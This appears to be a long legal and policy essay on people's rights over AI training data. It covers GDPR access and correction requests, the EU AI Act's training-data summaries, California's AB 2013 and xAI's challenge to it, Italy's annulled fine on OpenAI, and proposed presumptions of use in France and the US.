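Before a developer can give someone her data, it has to confirm that she is who she claims to be and work out which data are about her. Under OpenAI's privacy policy, which ConductAtlas quotes, the company may ask people without an account for more personal data and will refuse their request if it can't verify their identity. This is annoying for someone who wants the company to have less of her data, but without such checks, a violent former partner could get every address OpenAI had for the nurse by writing to it in her name.

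OpenAI asks for more information when someone wants a correction. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, people must supply enough detail to identify the error and show that it is false, including links to the chats in which it appeared and to any web pages those chats cited. OpenAI then checks whether the model repeats the claim. If it does, the company may try to correct the model with further training, prompt it to search the web for current information, or block the person's details from ChatGPT's answers. It can also block a single fact about a public figure without blocking other information about them.

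Critics say that this reverses the burden of proof. Under Article 12(2), the company has to show that it can't identify the person, but with such a form the person has to show that the company has her data. Asking for a link to the chat is reasonable if the complaint is about that chat, but much less so as a condition for searching the training data. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for private information, so a model that has memorized the nurse's phone number may well refuse to reveal it when she tries to collect evidence. And if ChatGPT does produce the number, it may have come from a web search rather than from training.

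OpenAI may also refuse a person's request to delete her data if it considers her a public figure, which generally means that she has a Wikipedia page. The Canadian regulators couldn't obtain enough evidence to judge how well this test works, and OpenAI gave them no figures on how often it manages to link a requester to the information in question.

### Disproportionate effort

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it shares training data only if it can link the data directly and uniquely to the person asking, mainly through an email address or phone number. If that person has a common name and no other verified detail, OpenAI says only whether the name appears in the data. It argued that going further would take disproportionate time and effort. Each search needs custom engineering and a lot of computing power, and the words next to a name may be about somebody else.

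The defence is weaker in Europe than it sounds. The GDPR excuses controllers from contacting everyone whose data they obtained elsewhere if this would take disproportionate effort, but the right of access in Article 15 has no such exception. A controller can refuse an access request that it can prove is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

The computing may also be manageable. At about four characters per token, ten trillion tokens of English text take up roughly 40 terabytes. A hundred computers each reading one gigabyte a second could read it all in about seven minutes, and one pass could look for thousands of people's details at once. The raw data would take longer, especially with images and video, and engineers would have to prepare the search. But a company that runs a language model over its training text to mask personal details already does far more computing than a search for an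 email address would need.

Sorting the matches is harder. Software can find a common name quickly, but somebody has to decide which of the 40,000 pages are about the nurse, and a mistake could give her a stranger's medical history. This is a good reason to ask her for more details, but it doesn't justify using only her email address if she offers them.

In May 2026, the Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had failed to give people access to their data in the training sets of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The federal office still considered the matter conditionally resolved. It accepted that OpenAI's new filter could greatly reduce the use of personal data in later models, and that few people ask for access to training data. It also reasoned that information may not count as a person's personal information if OpenAI can't link it uniquely to them. Quebec's regulator preferred to judge each case on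 its facts.

Two of these reasons are open to doubt. Few people ask partly because few know they are in the data, as the regulators themselves pointed out. And although OpenAI can't link a post to the dentist, her neighbours could still recognise her, so in Europe the post would be her personal data.

### Trade secrets

A developer could also argue that its training data are a trade secret. The EU's top court considered a trade secret defence in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check, and the credit agency wouldn't fully explain how it had assessed her. The court held that a company claiming secrecy must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which has to weigh the interests on both sides and decide how much the person may see.

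The case was about explaining automated decisions, but its reasoning probably applies to training data too. The strength of the defence depends on the question. A developer's competitors learn almost nothing if it confirms that it trained on the nurse's résumé, but they may learn a good deal if it names every company that sold it data. An authority could inspect the list of companies and tell her only which supplier had her details.

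Claims of confidentiality can also prove unfounded. In July 2024 the Austrian authority barred noyb from inspecting a letter from OpenAI. Eleven days later the authority confirmed that the letter wasn't confidential, and by then it had already sent noyb the whole letter.

### The claim that a model holds no personal data

Even if a model holds no personal data, as the Hamburg and Danish authorities have said, its developer would still have to answer questions about its datasets, which contain the pages themselves. The authorities' view would matter most if a developer deleted its datasets after training, because the model would then be the only place left to look for personal data. European regulators judge case by case whether a model is anonymous, so a developer can't assume that its own is.

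Nolte and colleagues argue that the rights of access, correction and erasure extend to any model from which someone could extract personal data by reasonable means. A developer could give a person access by asking the model a set of questions about her and sending her the answers, much as OpenAI already does when it checks a request for correction. The answers would be incomplete, since models don't output everything they have memorized.

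Correction is harder. Nolte and colleagues tried to change the US president's last name in GPT-J 6B, an older open model. The edited model gave the new name when they repeated the original question, and its answer to an unrelated question stayed the same. But when they asked about the president in a different way, it gave the old name. A developer that corrected the nurse's job title this way might therefore find the old one in answers to other questions. OpenAI's alternative, blocking her name, would hide accurate information about her as well as the mistake.

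### Whether the Digital Omnibus changes the right

A pending reform of the GDPR, proposed by the European Commission in November 2025, could narrow the right of access. An organisation could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The organisation would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive, and the proposal's preamble treats very broad requests as excessive.

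Supporters of a limit can point to the growing workload. According to William Fry, 42% of the complaints the Irish regulator received in 2025 were about access requests. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* reports that 45% more people contacted the regulator that year, largely because chatbots now help them write complaints.

The Dutch complainant would probably pass the test of purpose, since they wanted to learn how OpenAI used their data and to stop that use, but a researcher who sent requests to twenty developers to compare their answers might not. A request for all personal data used to train any model is broad, although a person who doesn't know what a developer holds can hardly be more specific.

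The Commission also proposed an unconditional right to object when a developer relies on legitimate interests to train AI. The reform could make it easier for people to keep their data out of future models but harder to find out what data earlier models were trained on. Until EU governments and the Parliament agree on a final text, Article 15 applies unchanged.

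## The view that a general summary is enough

An answer to an access request reaches one person, whereas the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require each developer to publish one description of its training data for everybody. The description covers the kinds and sources of data but not individual records.

### The case against listing every record

Developers object to full disclosure mainly because it would give away trade secrets. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, argued in a lawsuit that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Rival developers can buy similar chips and read the same research, so good data selection is one of the few advantages a company can keep secret. A competitor with a complete list of sources could copy a selection that took years of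 testing. The competitor would learn much less from a statement that the company licensed some news archives.

Cost is another objection. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 10 trillion words, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025). At 500 words per document, that would be 20 billion documents. A computer could easily list their web addresses, but the addresses wouldn't show who appears on the pages or who owns the text. Finding that out would be expensive and often impossible.

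A public list would also expose the people in the data. Hong and colleagues could find résumés and passport numbers in CommonPool because anyone can download its list of links, and a similar list for a commercial model would lead strangers to similar material. Listing users' chats would be worse, since a chat has no public address to link to, and a useful description of it might reveal what the user wrote. A public list would also create a security risk, because someone who knew exactly which small websites a developer relies on could plant false or malicious text there for the next model to learn from.

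These are good reasons not to publish every record, but weaker reasons for withholding records from a regulator or a judge, who can inspect them in confidence, as the EU's top court has required for other trade secrets. They also don't justify vagueness about facts that are easy to state and already partly public. Common Crawl releases its archive in dated versions, and AI Accountability Lab found that most developers who use it don't name the versions. Naming them would take one line and would let the nurse check whether the archive had copied her website.

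### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning.

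| Part of the form | What the provider must state |
|---|---|
| General information | The model's name and release date, the types of media, the amount of each in one of three broad ranges, languages, and the latest date of collection |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the rest |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and the types of media |
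| Other private datasets | Names if already public; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of the main domains |
| User data | Two yes-or-no answers, the services that collected the data, and the types of media |
| Synthetic and other data | The models that generated synthetic data; a description of anything else |
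| Processing | How the provider respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content |

The Commission required less detail about some kinds of data than others to protect trade secrets. It asks for little about licensed data because the copyright holders already know about the contracts they signed. That reasoning works less well for personal data. When a publisher licenses its archive to a developer, the people named in the articles are not parties to the contract and may never hear of it.

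The field on scraped websites is the most demanding. A large company must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped 20 million domains would have to list two million, but the nurse's personal website, with one résumé on it, would probably still be too small to appear. The list also leaves out sites that the developer obtained only through Common Crawl, because ready-made public datasets are reported in another field.

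The field on user data is much shorter. It has the two boxes that OpenAI answered differently, one for interactions with the model and one for the provider's other services, which can include email and social media. Providers don't have to state how many conversations they used, whether they removed names, or when the conversations took place. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers readers to the companies' privacy statements for more details.

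The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-source models are not exempt. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and may leave gaps if they explain why they can't retrieve the information. A company that modifies someone else's model only has to describe the data it added.

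### California's AB 2013

California's law, now section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems available to Californians that were released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists some of the required items: the sources of the data, when the developer collected them, whether it is still collecting them, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information.

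The statute lists twelve items in all. The developer must also give the number of data points, in general ranges if it prefers, describe the types of data points, and explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose. It must disclose whether it bought or licensed any of the datasets, whether they include aggregate information about consumers, how it cleaned them, when it first used them, and whether it used synthetic data.

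California's law is stricter than the European form, which has no direct question about whether the training data as a whole contain personal data. But a developer's "no" under California's law would be less informative than it seems, because the statute borrows the state privacy law's exception for most publicly available information. A developer could train on millions of web pages about named people and still argue that many of them don't count as personal information.

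AB 2013 exempts systems whose only purpose is security or aircraft operation, and systems built for national security or defence that only federal bodies can use. It sets no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called the law "modest on its face" and noted that the state had not yet enforced it.

### "Were my chats used?"

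Suppose the nurse has used five chatbots and wants to know whether the companies trained on her conversations. The European summaries are the natural place to look, since every company has to answer the same questions in them.

| Company and model | What the company discloses about chats |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "No" for the model, "yes" for other products. It "may use interactions" with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
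| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | "Yes" to both questions. Chats and coding sessions "may be used" if users send feedback or allow it |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | "We use data collected from users", such as chats with Gemini Apps, to train AI models |
| Meta, Muse Spark | On a general page about its training data, Meta lists "people's interactions with AI at Meta features" |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | "Yes" to both questions. It "may use interactions with Grok", subject to settings and opt-outs |

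She can learn that all five companies use some people's chats, but not whether they used hers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all write that they "may" use chats. The word is defensible because use depends on each user's settings, but it would apply equally if a company had used one chat in a thousand or nearly all of them. If she had switched training off and never clicked a feedback button, she could reasonably infer that Anthropic probably hadn't used her chats for Opus 5. She would still be relying on the company's promise, and would need to read its help pages to learn about the exception for conversations flagged by safety software.

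Anthropic's wording could also mislead her about the default. Its summary mentions users who choose to allow training, but not that the switch was already on when Anthropic asked them.

Google's description is more definite but less specific. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers a whole family of models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. It gives January 2025 as the knowledge cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro and adds that Google may update models later. If she first used Gemini in the summer of 2025, she can't tell which of these models, if any, could have learned from her chats. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* at least lists user data as part of that model's training dataset.

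On its training-data page, Meta describes its AI in general and says it uses publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts. She could learn there that conversations with Meta's AI features are also a source, but not which model was trained on them.

SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which xAI published under its new name, names only Grok in the field for user data. The opening table adds that the company trained on posts, images and videos from the social network X, and that it fine-tuned Grok 4.6 partly on "anonymized Cursor workflow data". Cursor is a tool for writing software, and a programmer who looked only at the field for user data would miss this use of its data. The company doesn't explain how it made the data anonymous.

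### What the companies leave out

The other fields are often vaguer than the form allows. For large public datasets, OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl, though Anthropic also mentions unspecified datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face. Google and xAI name none. Providers should indicate the nature of the content in their private datasets, and the Commission's first example is personal data. None of the four companies says whether its private datasets contain any. On the yes-or-no question about licensed data, OpenAI added a box marked "Other" and ticked it.

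None of the four supplies the list of domains. OpenAI describes kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". Anthropic gives the domain endings .com, .org and .net, which rule out very few sites. xAI does name its own platform, X.

Even completed fields can provide little information. In the eleven summaries Maynard compared, six models were in the top range for text (more than 10 trillion tokens) and five were in the range below (one billion to 10 trillion). The top range included both GPT-5.5 and an open model with only three billion parameters. In the range below, the largest dataset could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

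### How researchers have graded the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues turned the European form into 242 checks, weighted by importance. For each check, an evaluator gives 1 point if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or too vague. The checks for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, and those for accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score. One researcher scored each document and another reviewed the result, so the second assessment wasn't independent.

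A search in January 2026 found only four summaries, all from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft had answered that it follows the laws on personal information.

By the time enforcement began, the largest American developers had also published summaries, but their grades were mediocre. AI Accountability Lab, where two of the paper's three authors work, gives GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ for transparency, and Claude Opus 5, Muse Spark and Grok 4.5 a C. For usefulness, Gemini and Grok get a C and the other three a D+. Apertus and the French developer Pleias have published much fuller summaries, so the form doesn't prevent the larger companies from doing better.

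AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's answers in the user data field 45% for transparency, with 0% for clarity and 42% for completeness. The evaluators object that Anthropic doesn't list the services that collected the data, but they give the same answers 100% for correctness. They have no access to Anthropic's training data, so the 100% can't mean that they confirmed the answers.

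A high grade also doesn't show how much personal data a developer used. A company that trains on every chat it can get could earn an A+ by describing this clearly. Blankvoort and colleagues score only the fields that apply. Bria AI, which said it trained its image model only on licensed data, had little to disclose and got a B+ and an A.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), assesses everything a developer publishes. Its December 2025 edition has 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google notified users that it trains on their data but didn't disclose which products supplied the data for its flagship model. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency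 Report*, xAI did not earn the point for notifying users.

The index predates most of the European summaries, and comparing the two suggests that the law has had some effect. Google has since named Gemini Apps as a source in a document about a particular family of models, and xAI has ticked "yes" twice. These gains are small, but both companies had disclosed less before the AI Office could fine them.

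### xAI's case against California

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the law takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, because a trade secret loses its value once published. It also claims that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment and is unconstitutionally vague. In January, xAI asked the court to suspend the law during the case. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports its warning that enforcement would "gut the AI industry".

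On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. According to PPC Land, he accepted that xAI had the right to sue, partly because the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it. But to win on the property claim, xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret, and he found its argument too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals".

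The ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). A company needs to show more than a possibility to have a law suspended. California's Department of Justice called the decision a "key win" and promised to keep defending the law, CGTN (2026) reported.

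xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute, which exists to defend free speech, filed a brief against xAI on the speech claim. The Knight Institute argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

xAI's European summary, published in August, makes its property claim harder to believe, at least in its broadest form. The company told the public that it trained Grok on X posts, licensed images, users' conversations and Cursor data, and it did so without naming a single private supplier. California may require more, because developers there must give the "sources or owners" of their datasets. If that means naming every company that sold xAI data, the claim is much stronger. The statute doesn't define how specific a "high-level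 summary" must be, which also gives the complaint about vagueness some force. The European form at least has numerical thresholds, though the large companies have ignored the one for domains.

### Who can use a summary

Critics object that a summary can't support any individual claim. Matulionyte, in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, points out that copyright holders must first prove that a developer used their work, and that they also need to know this before they can negotiate a licence. The nurse has the same problem, since OpenAI's summary would be the same whether or not the training data included anything of hers.

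The Commission accepted this limit when it wrote the template. The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template properly, but it won't check whether the developer used a particular work or page. The Commission recommends that developers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used protected works from a domain that isn't on the published list. The nurse might qualify because she wrote her own résumé. The village dentist probably wouldn't, because someone else wrote the post about her. Developers are free to ignore the recommendation, and it doesn't cover chats.

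Defenders reply that summaries are meant to help regulators choose where to investigate. The Commission expects the summaries to support the enforcement of data protection law by collecting scattered information in one place. A regulator with limited staff could start with xAI's Cursor data and ask how the company anonymized it, or ask OpenAI why it ticked "no" for interactions with the model and then named ChatGPT. Because every company fills in the same form, a regulator can also see that several have left the same field vague and write to all of them at once.

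This reply is convincing for user data, where a company's "yes" identifies a practice that a regulator can examine, but much less convincing for web data. Without a list of domains, a regulator can't tell whether a company scraped patients' forums or people-search sites, and so has little basis for choosing which company to examine. Companies also write the summaries themselves, and a false "no" would give a regulator a reason to look elsewhere.

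The AI Office is investigating compliance, according to a Euractiv report cited by AI Accountability Lab. The threat of a fine could well persuade large developers to publish their domain lists, which would help website owners and regulators. But the nurse would still have no evidence about her own chats. Some American legislators have proposed subpoenas and legal presumptions for people in that position.

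## Who should lose when nobody can show what was used

Suppose the nurse sues a developer for training a model on the résumé she put online in 2016. She can show that the developer used Common Crawl. The developer answers that its filters may have dropped her page and that it kept no list of what they dropped. The judge may never find out whether the model learned from the résumé, but still has to rule, and will rule against whichever side has the burden of proof.

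### The ordinary rule and two reasons to change it

In most civil cases, whoever makes a claim has to prove the facts behind it. An English or American claimant must show that her account is more likely true than not, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Without this rule, anyone could accuse a company of anything and wait for it to prove its innocence. The nurse might well lose under this rule.

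Lawmakers can change this with a rebuttable presumption, which makes the court treat a fact as true unless the other side disproves it. Some presumptions only require the other side to produce evidence, so if the developer produced a credible record of a search that didn't find the résumé, the nurse would again have to convince the judge. Stronger presumptions also make the developer lose if the judge is still undecided.

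A common reason to shift the burden of proof is that the other side holds the evidence. A customer whose coat disappears from a cloakroom can't know what happened behind the counter, so English law makes the cloakroom show that it took reasonable care. The argument is even stronger for training data, because the developer also decides which records to keep. Under the ordinary rule, where the claimant must prove that their data was used, a developer may be safer in court if it keeps no records.

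The other reason is that mistakes in one direction may do more harm. Let *p* be the probability that the developer used the data, *C* the harm of wrongly rejecting a claim, and *D* the harm of wrongly ruling against a developer. Ruling for the claimant does less harm on average if

$$p > \frac{D}{C + D}$$

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the threshold is 50%, as under the ordinary rule. If wrongly rejecting a claim is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%. It also depends on what the claimant wants. An order to keep her phone number out of future training costs the developer little, so a modest probability might justify it. An order to delete a model could be very expensive, so the judge should want much better evidence. An easier rule also attracts more lawsuits, including bad ones, and the formula leaves out this important effect.

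### What data protection law already makes developers prove

Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes controllers responsible for following the law's main principles and requires them to be able to show that they do. Lawyers call this accountability. Article 7(1) applies the same idea to consent. If a developer relied on the nurse's consent to train on her chats, it would need a record of her choice, and couldn't just argue that she must have clicked "Accept".

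These rules mostly cover whether a use of data was lawful. They help less if the developer denies having the data, because it then has no use to justify. The nurse can send an access request to find out, but the answer depends on how well the developer searches.

Accountability matters more when a developer claims that its model contains no personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets a two-part test for calling a model anonymous. It must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and very unlikely that anyone could get such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident. Both parts must hold for every person in the data, so a model that outputs only the nurse's phone number would fail. The test counts only methods that someone is reasonably likely to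 use, so regulators may expect tougher testing for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can access.

A developer has a strong reason to want to pass. If it trained a model unlawfully but can demonstrate that the result is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later operation. A regulator could still punish the training. But a mere assertion of anonymity isn't enough, and the board lists the documents that regulators should ideally check:

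| Subject | What the developer should have on file |
|---|---|
| Privacy risks | An impact assessment, or the reasons for deciding that none was necessary |
| Internal advice | Any advice from the company's data protection officer |
| Design | The measures for each source of data, including relevant web addresses, and the attacks they guard against |
| Later stages | What it did throughout the model's life to keep personal data out or check for it |
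| Resistance to attack | Who tested the model, when and how, with the results |
| Information for others | What it told the model's users, or the people in the data, about the remaining risks |

This is far more than the public summaries contain, and the developer has to show it only to the regulator. It still can't be complete proof, because the EDPB accepts that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks, and that no item on its list is decisive. A regulator therefore has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

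The developer loses if the regulator can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures. The regulator may then find a breach of accountability, even if nobody has extracted anyone's details. For an infringement, it can impose a fine or temporarily restrict the processing. It can also order the developer to erase the unlawfully used part of a dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself. Any such order has to be proportionate, and the regulator may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

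The burden can extend to companies that use someone else's model. If the model retains personal data, they should check whether its developer trained it lawfully, for instance by finding out where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has ruled against the developer. The opinion advises regulators but doesn't bind courts, which may take a different view.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

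In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million for several breaches. One was that OpenAI couldn't show it had chosen a legal basis for training on personal data before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Others included failing to report a data leak to the authority and having no proper age checks.

According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), OpenAI submitted an impact assessment whose first draft was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. It submitted an undated assessment of its legitimate interests only after the authority asked for it, and later said it had finished the first draft of that assessment also on 24 February 2023.

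OpenAI began writing the assessment with outside lawyers on 11 January 2023. It argued that the GDPR hadn't applied to it before ChatGPT's launch. It had released ChatGPT as a research preview, and said its duties began once people in the EU discovered the chatbot and started using it as a service. The authority replied that the duties depend on a company's decision to offer a service, so they began on the day of the launch.

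OpenAI lost the point because it had no document to show that anyone there had considered the question in time. The authority didn't have to prove that nobody had. This rule is strict but fairly narrow, since a company could satisfy it with a dated memo and still have a bad legal argument. The authority left it to its Irish counterpart to decide whether legitimate interests justified the training.

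On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision. The judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) rests entirely on which country's authority could act. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU normally answers to the authority in the country where it has its main or only European base. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became that base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Italian authority opened formal proceedings and almost nine months before it imposed the fine.

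The Italian authority argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date. The court found no legal basis for separating finished breaches from continuing ones. It added that an authority would otherwise have to examine a breach in detail to find out whether it had the power to do so. The case should therefore have gone to Ireland as soon as the Irish base existed. The court didn't rule on OpenAI's nine other arguments, including the one about Article 5(2), so the judgment neither supports nor weakens the idea that a developer can lose for lack of proof.

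PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the full reasons became available on 28 May. A week later, the legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) criticised them in *Establish, Then Escape?*. They doubt that the Irish authority can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base in Ireland. If they are right, no authority may be able to act on how OpenAI behaved when it launched ChatGPT. A company with no base in Europe could also escape a pending fine by opening one there.

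The Italian authority still fines companies for preparing documents late. In July 2026 it fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000, partly because the company had prepared its impact assessment too late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

### France's presumption of use

Copyright holders have the same difficulty as the nurse, and a French bill would go further than data protection law to help them. Senator Laure Darcos introduced the bill in December 2025 to make it easier for authors, publishers and others to prove that an AI company used their work. The Senate passed it unanimously on 8 April 2026.

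Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, explains how the presumption would work in a civil case:

1. The claimant identifies a protected work and offers a clue that the company used it. The clue can come from how the company developed or deployed its system, or from what the system produces.
2. The judge decides whether the clue makes the use plausible.
3. If it does, the court presumes that the company used the work unless the company proves otherwise.
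4. The court then considers whether the use was lawful.

In the last step the company can still win, for example because it had a licence or European copyright law allowed it to copy the work for data mining. The senators replaced the word "exploitation" with "use" partly to keep this step separate, since "exploitation" already has a meaning in European copyright law. Accountability under the GDPR works almost the other way round, because it makes a company justify its use of personal data but gives a claimant less help in showing that any use took place.

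Dreyfus, another French law firm, suggests that it might count as a clue if a model reproduces a passage or an image in detail, or includes a photographer's watermark in its output. It might also count if the developer's own documents or a former contractor describe a dataset that contained the work. Asserting that every large model must have trained on cultural works shouldn't be enough.

A developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the work wasn't in its data. Dreyfus also mentions proof of a licence or a legal exception, but these are arguments that the use was lawful. Any of this would be easier if the developer had recorded where its data came from, what its filters removed and how it handled opt-outs. Under the bill, such records would therefore help even in disputes that never reached a court.

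The Conseil d'État, which advises the French parliament on bills, gave a favourable opinion on 19 March 2026. It considered that rules of evidence are a national matter, so France could adopt the presumption without breaching EU law. According to Dreyfus, its approval depended on the neutral word "use", protection for trade secrets, and limiting the presumption to civil cases.

A committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, then approved the bill without changes, and the Socialist group put it on the agenda for 19 November, a day reserved for the group's own proposals. The deputies ran out of time before they reached it (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026), so the presumption is not yet law.

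### The arguments over the French bill

Supporters of the bill say that an author can't prove what only the developer knows. The developer chose the data and can search the files, while the author can only study the model's output. Even if she formally reserved her rights, she may be unable to find out whether the developer respected them. Under the ordinary rule, her case then fails before a judge considers whether the use was lawful. Supporters add that the developer would have to supply only information it should have anyway, and that the judge can protect trade secrets by letting an expert see the data in confidence.

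Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, is among the bill's opponents. The lawyer Alexandre Rudoni argues against it in detail in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026). He says that French copyright law recognises presumptions, such as the one that helps an author prove she wrote a work, but that these start from established facts, while the bill's would start from a mere clue.

He also thinks almost any claimant could find one. He quotes a clause that lists resemblance between a work and a model's output as an example, and points out that works of the same genre or period usually resemble each other. The text Norton Rose Fulbright quotes has no such clause, but his objection would still apply if a judge accepted loose similarity. The bill's French word for plausible, *vraisemblable*, can also mean likely, and judges would have to decide how strong a clue must be.

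A good clue rarely appears unless the developer used the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge starts by putting the probability of use at 50%. A model produces something similar in style to 50% of the novels it trained on and 40% of those it didn't, so finding such a similarity raises the probability only to 50/(50 + 40), or about 56%. But if the model reproduces a particular watermark for 2% of the photographs it trained on and 0.01% of the others, finding the watermark raises the probability to more than 99%. The judge should therefore give the watermark much more weight. Even an exact quotation can mislead, as Cooper and colleagues showed when they got a model to produce a sentence that someone spoke after its training data ended.

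Rudoni's strongest objection is that a developer would have to prove that a particular work wasn't used, which he calls impossible among a model's billions of parameters. But a developer would search its datasets rather than the parameters, although a search may miss altered copies or files the developer has since deleted. The burden would be unfair if judges demanded certainty, and much more reasonable if they accepted a thorough search and good records. The bill doesn't specify what a developer must show.

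The Conseil d'État suggested that a court could appoint an expert. Rudoni replies that a claimant can already ask for one, so the presumption adds nothing. This is a good point if the developer's records are complete, because the expert can then report what is in them. But an expert can't recover records that don't exist. If the expert finds nothing useful, the author loses under the ordinary rule, even if the developer deleted the evidence.

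Finally, Rudoni fears copyright trolling, in which people bring many weak cases in the hope of a settlement. This is a serious risk because one clue about a dataset could support claims from everyone whose work might be in it. A company like Google could afford to defend itself, but a small French developer might pay to settle claims it could have won. Deputies had proposed 110 amendments to the bill's only article, so they will have much to debate if it returns.

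### Making silence the trigger

Other proposals would avoid some of these problems by penalising developers that don't disclose enough. In March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution calling for a rebuttable presumption that a developer had used protected works if it failed to meet its transparency duties. The European Commission would have to propose a law before anything changed.

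With this version, nobody would have to argue about whether two novels resemble each other. A developer could avoid the presumption by publishing what the law requires. But the trigger would have little to do with the individual work. Some of the largest developers have left out the list of web domains requested on the EU's form, and that omission alone doesn't make it more likely that they used a particular novelist's book. The presumption would partly penalize secrecy, and some people would probably win claims about works the developer had never used.

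Senator Peter Welch introduced the TRAIN Act in the US Congress in 2024 and again in 2025. The bill would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on her work ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena. The developer would then have to hand over copies of the works it used or records that identify them. If it didn't comply, a court could presume that it had copied her work.

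American litigants can usually demand documents from each other once a lawsuit has begun, so the bill would mainly help an author find out whether she had a case before paying for a lawsuit. She would need only a sincere belief to make a request, but a developer that answered would avoid the presumption. The bill would help her less if the developer truthfully replied that it had no records. Even with the presumption, she might still have to persuade the judge, because federal courts normally treat a presumption as requiring the other side only to produce evidence.

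### *Like Company v Google*

A case at the EU's top court shows how a claim about training can fail without a presumption. The press publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary because the Gemini chatbot's answers drew on its news articles. The Hungarian court asked the EU court several questions, including whether training a model on such articles infringes publishers' rights.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026 (Szpunar, 2026). He found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He therefore considered the questions about training hypothetical and advised the court not to answer them, though he gave his own views in case they were useful.

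He reached a different conclusion about the chatbot, accepting that Gemini had presumably used the articles to answer users' questions. When someone asks about the news, a chatbot can search the web, retrieve an article and base its answer on it, even if the article wasn't in its training data. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. An outsider can observe some of this process, because the answer may link to a recent article or contain facts from it.

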